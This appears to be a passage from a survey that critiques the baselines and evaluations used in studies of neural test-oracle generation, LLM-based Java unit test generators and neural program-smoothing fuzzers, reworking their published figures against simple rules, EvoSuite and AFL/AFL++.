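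Hossain and colleagues also noticed that the omission had probably lowered the other baselines' scores. JDoctor and the seq2seq network used the same EvoSuite prefixes, so the same 38 crashes should have exposed those bugs for them too, unless their own oracles interfered. JDoctor's oracles rarely would have, since their false positive rate was only 0.4 percent, yet the original paper reports that JDoctor found just one bug. The most likely explanation is that the evaluation counted "no exception" as an oracle when TOGA predicted it, but not when another tool generated no oracle. Hossain and colleagues couldn't confirm this, because neither the paper nor its published code recorded how the other tools were run. If they are right, JDoctor found close to 38 bugs, and TOGA's lead over it was about 19 bugs instead of 56.

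Their larger experiment used 25 Java projects and 223,557 tests generated by EvoSuite. They assumed that the latest stable release of each project was correct, so any oracle that failed on it was a false alarm. TOGA misjudged whether to expect an exception in 24 percent of the tests, and it recognized 19 percent of the exceptions that it should have expected. Always expecting no exception would have been wrong in 9 percent of the tests, since the other 91 percent called for none.

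TOGA's assertions did little better. Even where TOGA correctly predicted no exception, it wrote no assertion for 62 percent of the tests, and 47 percent of the assertions it did write were false alarms. Assertions that a value equals a particular constant had the highest false alarm rate, 74 percent, and in 93 percent of those false alarms the constant was 0 or 1. TOGA's lists of common values had led it to the right answer for the data structure that miscounted its items, but they also led it to assert that a stack was empty just after the test had added an item.

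Hossain and colleagues then planted 51,385 small faults in the projects and used only the tests for which TOGA had written a correct assertion. Running the test prefixes without assertions detected 20,597 faults. EvoSuite's own assertions detected another 9,814, and TOGA's assertions added another 105.

This is a regression experiment, which suits EvoSuite's assertions, whereas TOGA is meant to find bugs already in the code. But even without either tool's assertions, the test prefixes detected two thirds of the faults that any of the tests caught, about the same proportion as in Defects4J. Hossain and colleagues recommended that future studies use the "no exception" oracle as the baseline and report only what a method adds to it.

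Some of TOGA's weakness came from training on tests written by people, which look quite different from the EvoSuite-generated tests it had to complete. When the right assertion was among its candidates, TOGA chose it 96 percent of the time on developers' tests but 31 percent of the time on the EvoSuite tests in the original bug experiment. Dinella and colleagues reported this gap themselves and suggested training on EvoSuite's tests instead.

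### Copying a similar assertion

ATLAS, the first neural assertion generator, had a similar problem with a different simple method. *On Learning Meaningful Assert Statements for Unit Test Cases* (2020) describes ATLAS as a translation network trained on tests from Java projects on GitHub. Given a test prefix and the method under test, the network was trained to generate the assertion that the test's developer had written.

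In 2022, Yu and colleagues proposed looking up an assertion instead. *A Large-scale Empirical Study on Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. The approach first finds the test and method in the training data that most resemble the new ones, and copies their assertion. It then replaces any parts that don't fit the new test, such as a variable's name. The search can use a simple measure such as the Jaccard coefficient, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Two tests that share 30 of 50 distinct words have a similarity of 0.6.

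Yu and colleagues found that retrieval rivaled the neural network ATLAS. They also combined the two, and later work such as *Revisiting and Improving Retrieval-Augmented Deep Assertion Generation* (2023) continued this approach.

Retrieval is a good baseline for this task because assertions are repetitive and a project's tests often resemble one another. If researchers shuffle all the tests before dividing them into training and test data, a test in one set may have a near-copy in the other. Retrieval finds such copies easily, and a neural network can benefit from them unnoticed. To avoid this, Shin, Hemmati and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Evaluation Metrics for Neural Test Oracle Generation*, rebuilt the ATLAS data so that each project appears in only one set.

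The ATLAS comparison is limited because it counts an assertion as correct only if it matches the developer's word for word. Shin and colleagues give the example of a developer who asserted that a value is null, while the model asserted that the value equals null. The two assertions check the same thing, but the model's scored only 0.21 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. Shin and colleagues also found no significant correlation, across four oracle generators, between five text-based metrics and either coverage or mutation score. The seq2seq network in TOGA's paper matched 62 percent of the developers' assertions exactly, but found only 6 bugs out of a possible 120. Yu and colleagues' result therefore shows that retrieval is about as good as ATLAS at predicting what a developer would write, but not whether either finds bugs.

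The same caution applies to later improvements. Shang and colleagues fine-tuned 37 language models on testing tasks, using more than 3,000 GPU hours. The models beat ATLAS and other earlier methods on nearly every metric, but all the metrics for assertions were based on comparing text.

### Oracles from language models

The objection to TOGA's evaluation is now well known. The 2025 review *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* lists the missing baseline among the flaws that Liu and colleagues identified. Researchers who have since used language models to write oracles have handled exceptions in several ways.

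One way to measure what a neural oracle adds is to exclude the bugs that the rule would catch. TOGLL, which Hossain helped to develop after replicating TOGA, is a small language model trained on 159,073 tests from EvoSuite. The experiment in *TOGLL* (2024) used the same 25 projects and excluded every planted fault that the tests detected without assertions. TOGLL's assertions caught 13,318 of the remaining faults, including 1,023 that EvoSuite's assertions had missed, while TOGA caught only 105 that EvoSuite's had missed. EvoSuite itself caught 15,985. On Defects4J, TOGLL's explicit oracles found 106 percent more bugs than TOGA's. Because crashes are excluded, these gains come from the oracles.

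They are also real gains, but on a fairly narrow question. TOGLL learned from regression oracles, and the researchers judged its assertions on code they presumed correct. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) criticizes the evaluation for not checking whether TOGLL's oracles agree with what developers intended. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports evidence that language models tend to write oracles that capture what the code does instead of what it should do. It points out that many evaluations reward this because they check only that the tests pass and cover the code, and a test whose oracle agrees with a bug can do both.

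Some of these evaluations still omit trivial predictors. Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim (2026), in *Documentation vs. Code Patterns*, tested how well three systems recognize that a test should expect an exception. TOGLL and another language model, Doc2OracLL, scored between 92 and 100 percent on three datasets, while TOGA scored between 12 and 36. The score uses only tests for which "exception" is the right answer, so a program that always answered "exception" would get 100 percent and NoException would get zero.

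TOGLL doesn't give the same answer for every test. In the earlier experiment, it wrote 194,871 assertions for about 202,000 tests that needed one. But the scores leave out false alarms, which matter most when exceptions are rare. Only 2,899 of the 77,299 developers' tests in Hossain, Dwyer and Tasnim's new dataset simply expect an exception.

The researchers' main result is another reason to distrust a high score. Java documentation often has a special line that says when a method raises an exception. Deleting these lines, which a model would be expected to rely on, lowered accuracy by at most 0.54 percentage points, even among the tests that originally had them. TOGLL's correct answers often became wrong when the researchers replaced three or four words or symbols in the input, and the decisive ones were mostly formatting, such as line breaks.

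Another way to handle the rule is to choose bugs that it can't find. Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, took 36 recent Java bugs from the GitHub Recent Bugs benchmark and made sure that each one needed an assertion to expose it. NoException would score zero on this set, so any bug found is due to the model. This avoids the objection to TOGA. However, the results can't show how much a model adds to the crashes that a team would catch anyway, because the set excludes bugs that a crash would expose.

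Bodicoat and colleagues removed the original assertion from a test known to reveal the bug and asked a model to write a new one. They tested two older models, StarCoder and GPT-4o mini, because the bugs had appeared after those models' training data ended. When the prompt included the whole class under test, an average of 53.64 percent of attempts produced a test that failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one. The best combination, GPT-4o mini with the whole class and a few examples, reached 74.44 percent. Asking the model to reason step by step made the results worse, largely because more assertions failed to compile.

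The choice of benchmark can also unintentionally exclude exceptions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Consensus*, present CANDOR, in which several language models discuss whether an oracle matches a written description of the program. They report that its oracles are correct at least 21.1 percentage points more often than TOGLL's, on both correct and faulty code. Their benchmarks consist of short programming problems. In their running example, a function should square or cube certain numbers in a list and add everything up, but a faulty condition stops it from cubing any. It returns the wrong total and raises no exception, so NoException would miss the bug. The rule is a weak baseline on problems like this but a strong one on the large Java projects in Defects4J, so a comparison on one kind of program is little evidence about the other.

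Precision remains the biggest gap in these newer studies. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) reports precision for five language models, but only on ten Defects4J bugs. That precision measures agreement with oracles that the researchers derived by hand from requirements, not whether the models' oracles find bugs. Bodicoat and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure false alarms on bug-free code, although most code is correct.

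In their experiment, with the whole class in the prompt, 70.84 percent of attempts failed on the buggy version, and 53.64 percent of all attempts also passed on the fixed one. About three quarters of the failures therefore detected real bugs. This rate can't be fairly compared with TOGA's 0.38 percent, because every test in the experiment was already known to reach a bug, while nearly all of EvoSuite's prefixes reach none.

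Suppose instead that one test in a hundred reaches a bug. About 24 percent of the models' compiling tests failed on the fixed version of the code. If the same happened on ordinary correct code, 10,000 compiling tests would produce about 70 true alarms and 2,400 false alarms, for a precision of about 3 percent. The models might do better when the code they are given has no bug, but that needs measuring, and NoException should run on the same tests.

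## Test generators rerun beside the methods their papers left out

TOGA writes only the oracle of a test. Most newer tools use a language model to write the whole test, including the prefix, and their papers have often omitted one of two comparisons. Some compared a language model with EvoSuite but with no other kind of rule-based tool. Others compared elaborate language-model tools with each other but not with the plain model.

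### Search, symbolic execution and a language model

Abdullin and colleagues criticized earlier comparisons for using code that the models had probably seen in training, ignoring symbolic execution, and running each model only once although its replies vary. Their study compared EvoSuite with Kex, a symbolic execution tool, and TestSpark, a language-model plugin for a popular Java editor.

They started with the 199 bugs in GitBug Java and dropped those that needed a Java version too new for EvoSuite, leaving 136 bugs from 24 projects. For each bug, they picked a class that the developers had changed to fix it. Each tool had 120 seconds to write tests for that class with its default settings, and they repeated every run ten times. The team was well placed to run all three tools because Abdullin co-wrote the paper that introduced Kex, the other two researchers are co-authors of TestSpark, and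 Panichella is also a co-author of DynaMOSA, the search algorithm that EvoSuite used.

| | EvoSuite | Kex | TestSpark with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that compile | 97.30% | 99.99% | 57.97% |
| Mean line coverage | 46.44% | 38.60% | 38.13% |
| Mean branch coverage | 34.91% | 24.72% | 24.63% |
| Bugs reproduced, out of 136 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

TestSpark, which uses a language model, trailed the other two tools on coverage and reproduced no bugs. Compilation errors were a large part of the problem. In some of the classes that Abdullin and colleagues inspected by hand, all of TestSpark's tests compiled, and its coverage matched or beat that of the other two.

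Which tool comes first depends on the metric. EvoSuite had the highest mean coverage, but Kex had by far the highest median branch coverage, 18.61 percent against 4 to 6 percent for the others. On mutation score, Abdullin and colleagues conclude that the language-model tool, TestSpark, did best, but their numbers are mixed. TestSpark had the highest median, 6.32 percent, and won the most classes in pairwise statistical tests, with EvoSuite close behind. EvoSuite had the highest mean, 30.56 percent, which is so far above its median that it implies EvoSuite detected many planted faults in a minority of classes and few in the rest.

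The counts of 8 and 10 bugs for the rule-based tools, EvoSuite and Kex, are upper limits on what they would have revealed. All three tools generated their tests on the buggy version, and a bug counted as reproduced if any test gave a different result on the fixed version. That includes tests whose regression oracles had recorded the buggy behavior as correct, which would not have alerted a developer. TestSpark reproduced no bugs even under this lenient criterion.

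The 120-second limit also affects the ranking. Abdullin and colleagues chose it because it matches the limit in a yearly tool competition and how long a working developer would wait. They found classes where it was too short for Kex, which might have ranked higher with more time. TestSpark can't adjust to a time limit, and it took two to three minutes per class. The mix of projects matters too, since 70 of the 136 bugs came from one project and 29 from another.

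The choice of model mattered more than any of this. Abdullin and colleagues also ran TestSpark with GPT-4, a medium-sized Llama model and Code Llama 70b. With each of the three, less than 7 percent of the generated tests compiled and the tests covered less than 5 percent of the lines, mainly because the models accepted only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time, too few for many classes. GPT-4 failed for this reason in 1,229 of its 1,360 runs. A comparison with GPT-4 as its only language model would have made language models look nearly useless for this task.

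The study has no plain model, so it can't show whether TestSpark's machinery helped GPT-4o or held it back.

### Four tools and a plain model

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2026), in *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?*, tested TestSpark and three other tools against a simpler use of the same model. Each tool adds something different to the basic cycle of prompting, compiling and repairing:

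- **HITS** asks the model to split a method into slices, which are smaller blocks of code that belong together, and then to write tests for each slice.
- **SymPrompt** analyzes the method to list the paths that execution can take through it, and asks for a test for each path.
- **TestSpark** adds the code of any parent class to the prompt.
- **CoverUp** measures the coverage of the first tests, shows the model the lines they missed and asks for more.

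The inventors of these tools had evaluated them on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Konstantinou and colleagues suspected that the tools' gains came partly from comparison with weak baselines, meaning old models with poor prompts. They reran all four tools on GPT-4o mini and added what they call a plain model, which receives the whole class and a short request to write tests that fully cover one named method. They used every class in six Java projects, 393 classes and 3,657 methods in all, because earlier papers had tested on hand-picked classes.

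| GPT-4o mini | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score | Requests to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model, one method at a time | 49.95% | 35.33% | 33.82% | 11,718 |
| HITS | 42.43% | 29.49% | 27.97% | 23,865 |
| SymPrompt | 40.95% | 27.19% | 28.40% | 8,413 |
| CoverUp | 38.85% | 25.11% | 26.26% | 12,264 |
| TestSpark | 23.65% | 16.48% | 13.88% | 7,963 |
| Plain model, whole class at once | 33.53% | 21.05% | 22.08% | 1,510 |

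The plain model had the best totals on all three measures, and HITS, its closest competitor on coverage, made twice as many requests. Asking for tests of a whole class at once beat TestSpark on every measure with 1,510 requests, a fifth as many as TestSpark made. TestSpark was the only language-model tool in Abdullin and colleagues' study, so GPT-4o might have done better there with a simpler prompt. This evidence is indirect because the two studies used different models and different versions of TestSpark.

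Konstantinou and colleagues then combined the two plain approaches, asking for tests of the whole class first and then for tests of only the methods that still had uncovered branches. This reached 52.30 percent line coverage with 10,548 requests. The plain model working method by method covered fewer lines and needed more requests.

### Why the gains shrank

Konstantinou and colleagues think the four tools made up for limits in the models of their time, mainly GPT-3.5, that newer models don't have. This is plausible for HITS and SymPrompt, which mostly reorganize code already in the prompt. A stronger model can work out the paths through a method by itself.

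When the comparison was repeated on two other models, the plain model again had higher line coverage than HITS, at 52.34 percent against 41.84 with Llama 3.3 70B and 59.82 against 48.48 with DeepSeek V3. SymPrompt did worse on both models than on GPT-4o mini, apparently because it generated fewer tests. All six projects may have been in DeepSeek V3's training data, which runs to December 2024, but the tools that used it would have had the same advantage.

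The experiment lacks an important control, a run of the same five methods on GPT-3.5. Without it, the effect of the newer model can't be separated from the effects of other changes. The sample changed from selected classes to whole projects, which contain many short methods. That could hurt a tool like HITS, which is designed to break up complicated methods. The implementations may have changed as well, because Konstantinou and colleagues ran all four tools through ChatUniTest, a plugin with its own versions of them.

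### Holding the rerun to its own standard

When the plain model's tests fail to compile or run, it receives the errors and tries again, up to five times, with the whole conversation in its context. Konstantinou and colleagues gave it this repair loop because the four tools have one. The 11,718 requests come to about three per method, so roughly two thirds of them were repairs. The comparison therefore measures what slices, path lists and coverage reports add to a model that already has a repair loop.

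Counting requests also understates the plain model's token use. Every request contains the whole class, and every repair makes the conversation longer, so the methods might rank differently if compared by tokens.

Konstantinou and colleagues report that the plain model beat earlier tools by 17.72 percent on line coverage, 19.80 percent on branch coverage and 20.92 percent on mutation score. These headline figures are relative gains over HITS, equal to 7.5, 5.8 and 5.9 percentage points. On mutation score the strongest competitor was SymPrompt, which the plain model beat by 19.1 percent, or 5.4 points.

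The results for each project show a larger problem. HITS had the best branch coverage on four of the six projects, SymPrompt on one and the plain model on one. The plain model leads in the totals because they pool all the code, so large projects count for more, and because it covered 45.55 percent of the lines in one project, Amazon's Event-ruler, where the four tools covered between 9 and 16 percent. The table shows the averages with all six projects counted equally, and then with Event-ruler left out.

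| | Plain model | HITS | SymPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage, pooled as published | 49.95% | 42.43% | 40.95% |
| Line coverage, projects equal | 50.8% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Line coverage, without Event-ruler | 51.9% | 56.0% | 54.8% |
| Branch coverage, pooled as published | 35.33% | 29.49% | 27.19% |
| Branch coverage, projects equal | 38.3% | 42.9% | 38.5% |
| Branch coverage, without Event-ruler | 39.6% | 50.4% | 44.5% |
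| Mutation score, pooled as published | 33.82% | 27.97% | 28.40% |
| Mutation score, projects equal | 34.1% | 32.8% | 33.7% |
| Mutation score, without Event-ruler | 34.6% | 38.1% | 38.4% |

Leaving out a project after seeing its results is not a fair way to pick a winner. The plain model covered 50 percent of the lines in the Binance connector and CoverUp covered 84 percent, so leaving out that project instead would widen the plain model's lead in line coverage. But the order clearly depends on one or two projects. All four tools ran inside ChatUniTest, so a fault between that plugin and Event-ruler could have lowered all four scores. The paper doesn't discuss this possibility.

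Konstantinou and colleagues also make a more modest claim, which the data do support: the four tools show no consistent advantage over a model with a short prompt and a repair loop. This still counts against the tools, because they are meant to improve on the model.

The study also compares only neural tools, with no search-based tool such as EvoSuite. It shows that a short prompt can replace four elaborate tools, but not whether any of the five is better than EvoSuite. Adding EvoSuite would have been easy, because TestSpark can generate tests with it as well as with a language model, but Konstantinou and colleagues used only the language-model setting. They also discarded every test that failed on the current code, so the results don't measure how well the tools find existing bugs.

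### Baselines in papers from 2026

Some recent papers have much fuller sets of baselines. *Call-Chain-Aware LLM-Based Test Generation for Java Projects* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAT, which gives the model information about which other methods call the one under test and how to construct the objects involved. *Enhancing Automated Unit Test Generation for NLP Libraries Using Large Language Models* (Deljouyi, Panichella and Zaidman, 2026) presents LLMSuite, which runs EvoSuite's search and prompts a model for new tests whenever the search stalls.

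In *Test vs Mutant*, Chang, Fang and colleagues (2026) present AdverTest, which sets two models against each other. One plants small faults in the program and the other writes tests to detect them. In *LLM-based Low-Level Integration Test Generation for Java*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe IntTestGen, a newer tool from the group that built CANDOR. It shows the model examples of how the project itself uses the classes that a test needs.

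All four papers include a recent language-model tool and EvoSuite, which they give far more than its default 60 seconds. Three also have an arm that comes close to using the model alone.

| Paper and measure | New tool | Recent language-model tool | EvoSuite | Closest to the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, mean branch coverage | CAT, 73.2% | PANTA, 60.3% | 69.1% (15 minutes) | 57.4% |
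| Deljouyi and colleagues, median branch coverage | LLMSuite, 68.6% | CodaMosa-J, 58.0% | 53.3% (15 minutes) | 32.6% |
| Chang and colleagues, share of 200 bugs detected | AdverTest, 66.6% | HITS, 61.4% | 44.4% (500 seconds) | On a subset only |
| Xu and colleagues, mean branch coverage | IntTestGen, 83.7% | PANTA, 58.8% | 60.4% (5 to 60 minutes) | None |

The main effect of including EvoSuite in these papers is to shrink the improvements they can claim. CAT's branch coverage is 13 points higher than that of PANTA, a language-model tool that repeatedly shows the model the paths its tests have missed. Wang and colleagues also report that CAT's lead over EvoSuite is 4 points, and that EvoSuite did best on five of the 14 projects. If Wang and colleagues had compared CAT only with PANTA, which they call the state of the art, their paper would not have shown that EvoSuite, first released in 2011,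 had higher line and branch coverage than PANTA on these classes.

LLMSuite's lead in mutation score also depends on the baseline. Deljouyi and colleagues compared it with EvoSuite, which is rule-based, and with CodaMosa-J, their Java version of an earlier tool that also combines search with a language model. The median score was 63 percent for LLMSuite, 58 for EvoSuite and 52 for CodaMosa-J, so LLMSuite's lead was 11 points over CodaMosa-J but 5 over EvoSuite. CodaMosa-J had higher branch coverage than EvoSuite despite its lower mutation score. The classes also come from natural-language-processing libraries, which Deljouyi and colleagues chose because EvoSuite struggles to invent suitable inputs for them, so EvoSuite's results there are a poor guide to its performance on ordinary code.

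In Chang and colleagues' experiment on Defects4J, EvoSuite had the best line coverage, 69 percent against 62 percent for AdverTest. But it detected only 44 percent of the bugs, against 67 percent for AdverTest, even though regression experiments like this one suit EvoSuite's assertions. A paper that reported only coverage would have ranked EvoSuite above AdverTest.

### What the model-only arms show

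All three ablations that come close to testing the model alone did much worse than the full tool. Wang and colleagues removed CAT's information about callers and constructors but kept everything else, including up to ten rounds of generation per method. Branch coverage fell from 73.2 to 57.4 percent, below both PANTA and EvoSuite. In Deljouyi and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's tests without the search reached less than half of LLMSuite's branch coverage. Chang and colleagues stopped AdverTest after its first round on a sample of 50 bugs, and it detected 13 of them instead of 27.

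Konstantinou and colleagues' result seems to contradict this, since their plain model beat the elaborate tools. The reason may be the kind of help each tool gives. HITS and SymPrompt rearrange code the model can already see. CAT adds facts from other files, and AdverTest adds the results of running the tests on faulty versions of the program. Even a better model can't infer either of these from the class alone. CoverUp doesn't fit this explanation, though, because it also gives the model new information and still trailed the plain model.

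The models differ as well. CAT ran on Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small open model, and the test on the sample of 50 bugs used GPT-OSS-120B, another open model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable model may infer some of the context on its own, which would reduce CAT's advantage.

Chang and colleagues reran HITS and ChatUniTest on newer models than those in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, and the results depended heavily on the model. EvoSuite detected 44.4 percent of the bugs, while HITS detected 61.4 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 33.9 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. ChatUniTest detected fewer bugs than EvoSuite with both models. AdverTest led HITS by 5 points with DeepSeek and 23 points with GPT-OSS. The paper's significance test pools the two models, so it can't show whether the 5-point lead is more than noise. None of the studies discussed here used the strongest commercial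 models of late 2026, so the ranking could easily change again.

Chang and colleagues also tested AdverTest with faults planted by MAJOR, an established rule-based mutation tool, instead of by a language model. This version detected 23 of the 50 bugs, compared with 27 using the language model's faults and 17 using only coverage reports. MAJOR therefore provided most of the benefit of planted faults, and a difference of four bugs in a sample of 50 is small.

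### How long each tool ran

Fifteen minutes is a generous limit for EvoSuite, but some of the new tools take much longer. CAT used an average of 2.72 hours per class, about eleven times as long as EvoSuite. PANTA normally runs for a third of CAT's time, so to compare the two fairly, Wang and colleagues also let PANTA run for as long as CAT did on each class. PANTA's line coverage rose from 69.5 to 73.1 percent, which reduced CAT's lead from 12.5 points to about 9, and its mutation score didn't improve.

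They didn't do the same for EvoSuite. It probably wouldn't have made much difference, because Xu and colleagues let EvoSuite run for up to an hour on the same 130 classes, and half of the searches finished within 55 seconds.

The budgets in Chang and colleagues' paper are harder to interpret. They gave EvoSuite 500 seconds per bug and describe this as comparable to AdverTest's running time of 485 seconds. But the 485 seconds are per method, and their Defects4J sample has about three methods per bug. If both units are reported correctly, AdverTest had about three times as long as EvoSuite on each bug.

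### One baseline, two very different scores

Wang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues are the same five researchers, listed in a different order. Both papers run EvoSuite 1.2.0 on the same 130 classes from Defects4J, but its line coverage is 72.3 percent in the CAT paper and 61.5 percent in the IntTestGen paper. PANTA's line coverage is nearly the same in both (69.5 and 68.8 percent), so the classes and the measurements seem to match. Part of the gap comes from how the scores are averaged. The IntTestGen paper averages EvoSuite's score over classes and IntTestGen's over projects. Averaged over projects, EvoSuite scores 63.0 percent.

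The rest comes from a few projects where the two papers disagree wildly:

| EvoSuite's line coverage | In the CAT paper | In the IntTestGen paper |
|---|---|---|
| Joda-Time | 86.1% | 9.0% |
| JacksonDatabind | 73.5% | 9.4% |
| JacksonXml | 63.2% | 0.0% |
| Commons Csv | 30.1% | 89.4% |

Xu and colleagues say the scores are low because EvoSuite can't work out the order in which a project's methods must be called. That can't be the main reason, since EvoSuite covered 86 percent of the same Joda-Time classes in Wang and colleagues' paper. Failed runs are a more likely cause, because Xu and colleagues scored a class as zero if EvoSuite produced nothing usable for it. Wang and colleagues also configured EvoSuite more carefully, letting it reach private methods and create stand-ins for missing objects, though something seems to have gone wrong in their run on Commons Csv.

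Counting a failure as zero is reasonable for a developer who wants to know what the tool will deliver today, but misleading as a measure of what search-based testing can do. Newer versions of Java raise the same question. Xu and colleagues report that EvoSuite can't process Java 17 and completed only 4 of the 30 classes in their second benchmark. Google's adk-java was among the projects where it failed, but Wang and colleagues report 43 percent line coverage for EvoSuite on classes from the same project.

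As a rough calculation, if EvoSuite gets the better of its two scores on each of the 14 Defects4J projects, it averages 81.1 percent line coverage and 79.6 percent branch coverage, compared with 82.0 and 73.2 for CAT. This favors EvoSuite, because the better of two runs is partly luck and the two configurations were different. IntTestGen would still be ahead, at 88.8 and 83.7. But CAT's lead over EvoSuite in line coverage would shrink to 0.9 points, and EvoSuite would lead CAT by about 6 points in branch coverage.

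## Fuzzing and other code tasks rerun against current tools and simple methods

Since 2018, two research teams have built fuzzers in which a neural network decides which parts of an input to change, and have reported up to three times the coverage of existing tools. Their papers compared these fuzzers with earlier neural ones and with AFL, but not with AFL++, AFL's successor. In 2023, Nicolae and colleagues tested the neural fuzzers against AFL and AFL++, and the neural fuzzers usually lost. The team that built the earliest of the neural fuzzers replied that errors in the rerun caused this result.

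### How a network can steer a fuzzer

Most of an ordinary fuzzer's random changes are wasted, because only a few bytes decide which code runs. Neural program smoothing is a way of finding those bytes. She, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *NEUZZ*, introduced it with a fuzzer called Neuzz, which works in five steps:

1. AFL runs for an hour to collect a set of inputs, with a record of the edges that each input reaches. An edge is a jump from one block of code to another, and fuzzing researchers usually measure coverage in edges.
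2. A small neural network trains on these records. It takes the bytes of an input and predicts which edges the input will reach.
3. Neuzz picks an input and an edge and calculates the network's gradient, which measures how much a small change to each byte would alter the prediction for that edge.
4. Neuzz changes the bytes with the largest gradients most aggressively and runs the program on the results.
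5. It keeps the inputs that reach new edges and retrains the network.

The fuzzer needs the network because a program has no useful gradient. She and colleagues give the example of code that computes 3 to the power of a + b and has a bug in a branch that runs only when the result is between 1 and 2. For that, a + b must be between 0 and about 0.63, so random changes to a and b are unlikely to trigger the bug. A network trained on the branches on either side replaces the sudden jumps with a slope that the fuzzer can follow toward the buggy branch.

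### What "three times the coverage" meant

Dongdong She and colleagues reported that Neuzz found three times as many edges in 24 hours as the other fuzzers. They named ten rivals but included only five in the 24-hour comparison on ten real programs. They compared Neuzz with the other five on smaller tests or on published scores for artificial bugs.

The comparison counts only the edges that a fuzzer added to those its starting inputs had already reached. The paper also gives the starting coverage, so it is possible to calculate the total. These are sums over the ten programs:

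| Edges reached | AFL | Neuzz |
|---|---|---|
| By the starting inputs | 46,022 | 46,022 |
| Added in 24 hours | 9,123 | 24,317 |
| Total | 55,145 | 70,339 |

Neuzz added 2.7 times as many edges as AFL, but its total coverage was only 28 percent higher, so "three times the coverage" does not mean that Neuzz tested three times as much of each program. Added edges are still a fair measure of what a fuzzer contributes, and later edges are harder to reach.

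One of the rivals missing from the 24-hour comparison was Angora, a rule-based fuzzer that tracks which input bytes affect each condition and searches for values that change the outcome. Two years later, *MTFuzz* (She, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) included Angora when it tested a second neural fuzzer, whose network also learns to predict how close an input came to an edge and which function calls led to it. The paper ranked Neuzz second, behind MTFuzz. Angora could run on only six of the ten programs, but on those six it added 26 to 40 percent more edges than Neuzz, depending on the compiler. MTFuzz beat Angora on all six.

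The MTFuzz paper also shows that Neuzz's earlier lead over AFL was unstable. On the image library libjpeg, the original Neuzz paper reported 1,022 added edges for Neuzz and 94 for AFL. With the same version of libjpeg and the same type of compiler, the MTFuzz paper reported 719 and 671. AFL also beat Neuzz on `nm`, one of the ten programs, where Neuzz had previously led. Each experiment began with a new hour-long AFL run, so different starting inputs may explain some of the change.

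### More programs, and a look inside the method

In 2022, Wu, Jiang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Neural Program-Smoothing-based Fuzzing*, reran Neuzz and MTFuzz on 28 programs. Nine came from the original papers, and the other 19 were programs that fuzzing researchers often use. On average Neuzz found 10.5 percent more edges than AFL and MTFuzz found 8.9 percent more. Separating the original programs from the added ones gives a very different picture:

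| Mean edges added | AFL | Neuzz | MTFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 programs from the original papers | 15,621 | 26,081 | 29,388 |
| 19 added programs | 22,466 | 20,649 | 18,603 |
| 18 added programs, without libsass | 12,660 | 12,756 | 12,249 |

Neuzz beat AFL on all nine original programs, by 67 percent on average, but on only 10 of the 19 added ones. It trailed AFL on average across the added programs because of libsass, where each fuzzer found more than 130,000 new edges, enough to dominate the average. Without libsass, the two are nearly equal. Neuzz's original lead therefore came partly from the researchers' choice of programs. Five of the nine original programs belong to the same package of tools for reading compiled programs, and Neuzz did unusually well on all five.

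Wu and colleagues also count edges differently, arguing that the original measure doesn't match the signal the fuzzers use to decide which inputs to keep. By the original measure, Neuzz's average lead over AFL was 35 percent, still far below the 2.7 times originally reported.

They then tested whether the gradients helped by reversing them, so that Neuzz concentrated on the bytes with the smallest gradients. Average coverage fell from 22,395 to 20,724 edges, which suggests that the gradients carry information. But even with the gradients reversed, Neuzz still did slightly better than AFL, which covered 20,265 edges. Replacing the network with three designs that were more elaborate changed coverage by between 1 and 3 percent.

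AFL's default setting probably made it a weaker baseline than it needed to be. The version tested first makes a fixed list of changes to each input, such as flipping every bit in turn, and then makes random combinations of changes. The random stage found 2.256 new edges per second, compared with 0.099 for the fixed stage and 0.259 for Neuzz. AFL's overall rate was 0.235. A rough calculation from these averages over all the programs implies that AFL spent only about 6 percent of its time in the random stage. AFL has a setting that skips the fixed stage, but any gain in coverage from using it would have been smaller than these rates suggest, because new edges become harder to find and the random stage partly depends on inputs from the fixed one.

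Wu and colleagues used the same idea to improve Neuzz. Their fuzzer, PreFuzz, adds a random stage that reuses code from AFL, and it stops targeting edges whose neighbors other inputs have already reached. It found 32,042 edges on average, 43 percent more than Neuzz. Adding only the random stage raised Neuzz to 28,636 edges, so about two thirds of PreFuzz's gain came from a technique that AFL already had.

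PreFuzz was compared with only one rule-based fuzzer, AFL. AFL++ did not exist when Neuzz came out, and its paper appeared in the same year as MTFuzz's, but by the time of PreFuzz in 2022 it was well established and included many successful ideas from fuzzing research. Leaving out AFL++ was common. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found that 35 percent of 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 compared their method with AFL, and 9 percent with AFL++.

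### The comparison with AFL++

Nicolae and colleagues ran each fuzzer 30 times for 24 hours on each of 23 programs, or 690 days of computing per fuzzer. The study took more than 11 years of CPU time and 5.5 years of GPU time. Only the neural fuzzers used GPUs, so the classical ones ran on cheaper hardware.

AFL reached more code than Neuzz on 20 of the 23 programs and more than PreFuzz on 18. AFL++ had the best coverage on ten programs. Nicolae and colleagues left MTFuzz out, so the study provides no direct evidence about it.

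They blame both the earlier comparisons and the method. The earlier comparisons ran the classical fuzzers in a slow configuration. Speed matters a great deal because classical fuzzers' advantage over cleverer methods is the number of inputs they can try. A common way to gain speed is persistent mode, which feeds many inputs to one running copy of a program instead of restarting it each time.

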